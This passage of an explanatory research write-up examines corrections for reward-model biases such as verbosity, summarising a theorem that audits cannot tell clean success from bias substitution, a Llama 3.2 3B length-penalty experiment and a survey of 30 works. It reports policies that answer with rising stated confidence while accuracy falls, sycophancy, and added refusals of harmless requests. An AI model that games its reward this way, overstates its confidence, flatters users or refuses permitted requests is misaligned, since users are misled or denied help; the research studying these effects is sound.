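This classification counts a shift in either direction, so a length correction that also made a policy less overconfident would be a "contaminated" success, even though most developers would welcome both changes.

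### Why an audit cannot tell them apart

The proof that audits cannot distinguish these outcomes uses a small example in which the reward is the sum of length, confidence and substance, but true quality is substance alone. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a fixed set of audit answers in which the three features are uncorrelated, and subtract length from the reward.
2. Take four starting policies that differ only in which features occur together in the answers they write. In one policy's answers, for instance, longer answers may have less substance.
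3. Train each policy on the original reward and on the corrected one. Rewarding length also raises whatever goes with length in that policy's answers, so removing length from the reward takes this indirect effect away.
4. Compare the results. With normally distributed features and a KL penalty of strength 1, the change in confidence is minus the correlation between length and confidence, and the change in quality is minus the correlation between length and substance.

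| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5 for confidence. The negative sign makes confidence rise.)

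The audit answers, their features and both versions of their scores are the same in all four cases, so any test computed from them gives the same result in each. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer doesn't help, because those values are the same too. The missing information is how length relates to substance and confidence in the answers each policy writes.

The theorem shows that an audit can fail completely, not that audits are usually uninformative. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of labelling error and optimised policies against each, using the other reward models to measure quality. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the answers chosen by best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that the audit answers do not come from the starting policy.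 If they do, an analyst can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, but the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

A developer can distinguish the outcomes by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measuring true quality and the untargeted features in both policies' answers. Best-of-N sampling can substitute for training and takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two different starting policies. Even then, the developer can rule out shifts only in the features they measured.

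They also advise reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty, but leaves every ranking unchanged. Some of a correction's apparent effect may therefore come from weaker optimisation.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

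| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the stronger penalty, answers became shorter, as intended. But on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, the policy's stated confidence rose slightly while it got far more answers wrong. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the decline. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

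The paper classes this as harmful bias substitution, arguing that the penalty discouraged hedging and the policy learned to earn reward by sounding confident instead. The evidence supports the harm better than it supports this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four-fifths of the growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The researchers also did not test whether sounding confident earned the policy more reward. Without the small rise in confidence, the same result would count as overcorrection.

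The penalty may also have had little bias to correct. Without it, answers grew by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token cap limited their growth. In the rewriting experiment with mathematics problems, the same reward model already gave verbose solutions lower scores. The experiment covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

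Sycophancy did not clearly change in the training run, although a preference for short answers could favour it. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

### Two corrections on five reward models

The same researchers compared post-hoc calibration with removing a verbosity direction. The second correction comes from *One Bias After Another*, and Lamparth had helped develop it. For each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, once with each correction and once with neither. The table shows how often the corrected choices beat the uncorrected ones after controlling for length, so 50% means no difference.

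| Reward model | Post-hoc calibration | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration almost eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length, but it clearly improved the choices of only one newer reward model and made those of two others worse. Its effects on these choices were small, though, and the researchers used one standard setting without tuning it for each model.

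Removing the direction raised measured quality for four of the five reward models but lowered it for AllenAI's. In that model, the correction had moved the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question from −0.06 almost to zero. A correction can therefore succeed on the comparisons that best-of-N sampling makes and still lower measured quality. None of these tests tracked confidence or other untargeted features, so the losses could come from either overcorrection or substitution.

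### Do corrections raise quality?

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, although the evidence for two of these comes from the comparison of five reward models. Another 12 reported higher quality after optimisation but did not report enough about other features to rule out a shift in them. The remaining 13 did not isolate how a correction affected the quality of a policy's answers.

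Some results support removing the proxy part of a score. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained policies on a reward with a length component removed. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and the answers were shorter. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found higher length-controlled win rates and shorter answers in all seven settings they tested, which covered best-of-N sampling and three training methods.

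Such results are stronger evidence than an audit because they come from the answers of optimised policies. If the measure of quality is complete, it also matters less whether a success is clean or contaminated, because the total already includes any harm from a shift in confidence or tone.

Most of these measures are probably incomplete. Many of the studies relied on LLM judges, which may reward the same features that replaced length. Length-controlled win rates can also still vary with length. Yuan and colleagues (2025) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for answers of different lengths. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of its trained policies, and few tracked any features they did not target. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did count refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points under best-of-N sampling.

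The survey doesn't show that any of the 12 corrections failed, and some may have been clean successes. Measuring factual accuracy, stated confidence and sycophancy in the policies already trained with these corrections could show which ones were.
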